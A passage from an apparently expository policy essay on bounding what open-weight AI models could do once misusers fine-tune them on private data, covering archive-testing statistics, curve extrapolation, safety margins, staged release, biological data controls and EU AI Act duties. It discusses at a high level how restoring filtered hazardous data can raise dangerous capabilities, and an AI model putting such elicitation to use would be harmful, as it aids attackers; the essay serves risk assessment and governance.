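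A few archives also tell us little about the rest. Suppose a developer tests ten archives, chosen at random, and none produces a large gain. At 95% confidence, the share of archives that would produce one could still be as high as 26%, because

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Ruling out that more than one in a thousand archives would produce a large gain would take tests on about 3,000 archives, with none showing such a gain. The holders willing to lend their data are also not a random sample. Borrowed data are therefore much more useful for disproving a bounding claim, which takes only one bad result, than for confirming one.

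A developer that cannot get access to secret data could test on a substitute. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments that AI companies can sign, includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of testing methods. A proxy might use harmless records with a similar structure and level of difficulty. Someone with access to the real secrets would have to judge whether the proxy was a fair substitute, and everyone else would have to trust that judgment.

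### Estimating what a larger archive would do

A developer that has some relevant data can train on different amounts of it and plot the curve that was missing from OpenAI's study. Extending that curve to larger archives is harder. Suppose a model scores 50 on the brewing exam after training on 100 pages, 56 after 1,000 and 60 after 10,000, and the threshold is 70. The last tenfold increase added 4 points. If every further tenfold increase also adds 4, the model will cross the threshold at about 3 million pages, which a large company might well have. But the gains may be shrinking. The last one was two-thirds the size of the one before, and if that continues, the most the model can ever reach is

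60 + 4 × (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …) = 68.

Both curves fit all three measurements exactly, but only one crosses the threshold. More measurements would help, but the developer can take them only with its own data. Extending either curve to a larger archive also requires assuming that the additional records resemble those already tested. Private records may be valuable because they contain something different. For example, one page that explains why the fourth tank fails could be more useful than another million pages about yeast.

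### Restoring filtered documents and leaving a margin

A developer that filtered hazardous documents out of pretraining can train the model on them before its worst-case test. It already has the documents and needs nobody's permission, so it can begin at once. Any attacker who can find the same documents will try this, so a test that omits it understates what such an attacker could achieve. Experiments with filtered models suggest that this training can substantially increase hazardous capabilities.

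Restoring public papers that were filtered out of a model's training data tests only a gap that the developer knows about. Data from a company's failed production runs may affect the model quite differently. A developer that never filtered its data cannot run this test, because it has no removed papers to restore.

Whatever remains unmeasured has to go into a safety margin. Let S be the developer's worst-case score and T the threshold. Let g be the largest gain that any outsider could get from private data, u the improvement in outsiders' methods after the test, and ℓ the developer's lead in method and computing power. The release is safe on this measure if

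S < T − (g + u − ℓ).

Suppose S is 60, T is 70, ℓ is 10 and u is 3. If private data can add 10 points, the developer needs a score below 67 and can release the model. If private data can add 18 points, it needs a score below 59 and must hold the model back. Published results don't settle which figure to use. The gains described so far run from nothing on one of Cisco's tests to 18 percentage points for the drug companies' joint model. (Points on different tests are not really comparable, which makes the choice harder still.)

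A margin on the hardest step would be safer than a margin on the average, because an average can hide a large gain at one difficult step, as in the orchard yeast example. A developer that sets a generous margin for every step will sometimes withhold a model that would have done no harm, and people who would have used it for medicine or network defence will go without it.

### Releasing in stages and testing again

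Hosted fine-tuning lets outsiders train a model on their own data without downloading the weights. Thinking Machines Lab offers this through its Tinker service. The lab suggests using hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary paid access and open weights, because the provider can still monitor use and revoke access.

With its customers' permission, the provider could run the same capability tests on every customised model and look at the largest gains. Unlike any laboratory test, this would cover models trained on outsiders' own data. If a thousand companies had trained on their own records and none of the resulting models came near the threshold, that would be much better evidence than a guess at g.

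But customers with the most sensitive records are the least likely to upload them. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning to release open weights would not want to block harmful training data at this stage, because it wants to see realistic misuse. They add that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. That seems right, but it would be even easier for a malicious user who expects the weights to come out in three months to wait for them.

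Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that each time access widens, more people can misuse a model, and it has not yet settled what evidence should justify the next step. Another halfway option is to release most of the model and keep a few layers on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that researchers know much less about how well hiding layers would protect large ones.

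After a full release, a developer can repeat its worst-case test whenever new data or methods appear. A bad result can give defenders some warning and change the decision about the next model, though the released copies can't be recalled. The developer can also look for dangerous derivatives. The EU Code's examples of monitoring include watching software repositories and public forums, and researchers have built tools that use a model's weights to identify the earlier model it came from. These searches won't find derivatives that their makers keep private, and Casper and colleagues say that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break their rules.

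### Controlling the most hazardous biological data

Governments and research funders could also try to limit who holds the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to how much the data could help an AI model gain worrying abilities. Each higher level adds access controls. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but a dataset about a dangerous organism could still get a low level if a model would learn little of concern from it.

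The proposal has a fair amount of support in principle. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* says that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of early genetic engineering. Guerra points to human genome data as a precedent. Sensitive genome records stay off the open internet, but researchers who need them can apply for access.

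Controls like these complicate the bounding claim. They keep hazardous data away from most attackers, but also out of the developer's pretraining and test. The approved laboratories then have the kind of data advantage that the test misses. The controls are probably still worthwhile, because limiting the data to a few vetted holders is safer than letting anyone download it. They would be better if they also let a government institute use the restricted data to test open-weight models before release.

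The strongest practical objection is that restricting data could slow the response to an epidemic. In the first weeks of an outbreak, researchers everywhere need data about the new pathogen, and the rules may restrict those data. An exemption would have to work within days. The rules would also slow more ordinary research, especially at small laboratories without staff to handle applications. The US National Academies have favoured keeping important biological datasets accessible while watching for signs of dangerous capabilities.

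It is also hard to decide which data belong at which level. A Lawfare discussion with some of the proposal's creators covers why it is difficult to classify data by the capabilities they give a model instead of by pathogen. The right level depends partly on models that do not exist yet, so a dataset that looks harmless this year may need a higher level in two years, after people have already copied it. The controls therefore work best for data that nobody has published, and they depend on someone predicting the danger.

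### What European law requires

The EU Code comes closest to a legal standard for worst-case testing. It commits signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they consider. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, and the Code gives fine-tuning as one method. Someone with a stolen archive can draw out more than someone without one, so on a natural reading developers should allow for such an archive. But the passage does not mention what data these actors have, and developers write the scenarios themselves. A developer that considers only attackers with public data may therefore meet the commitment without testing what private data would add.

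Other parts of the Code are more useful here. Signatories must include a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability and for improvements made after testing, though the Code sets no figure for it. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for release would stop being valid. For an open-weight model, those conditions should probably include someone training it on a good private archive. The public will see at most a summary of what signatories tell the Office.

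The Code also lets a developer skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. This exemption is risky here because two models with equal scores may learn very different amounts from the same archive.

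Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories, but not Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Thinking Machines Lab. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, the law behind the Code, but they can show in other ways that they comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

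The safety duties cover only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The larger gpt-oss model may fall below that threshold. An H100 processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so its 2.1 million processor-hours of training come to at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

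The Act puts very little responsibility on most people who modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original training's computing power. For gpt-oss, that threshold would be about 700,000 processor-hours, or nearly $2.9 million at the rate estimated for Bloomberg's model. The drug companies' work on OpenFold3 took about 58,000 processor-hours. A company could train gpt-oss on its entire archive and publish the result while staying far below the threshold.

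*General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, instead treats the one-third figure as only a rule of thumb for the real test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test would suit private data better, because fine-tuning on such data can change a model's capabilities using very little compute. The FAQ says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

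Anyone who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the safety duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Below the threshold, other laws still apply, and a person who trains a model to help with an attack may well be committing a crime, but a well-meaning company that accidentally publishes a dangerous specialist model may have broken no rule.
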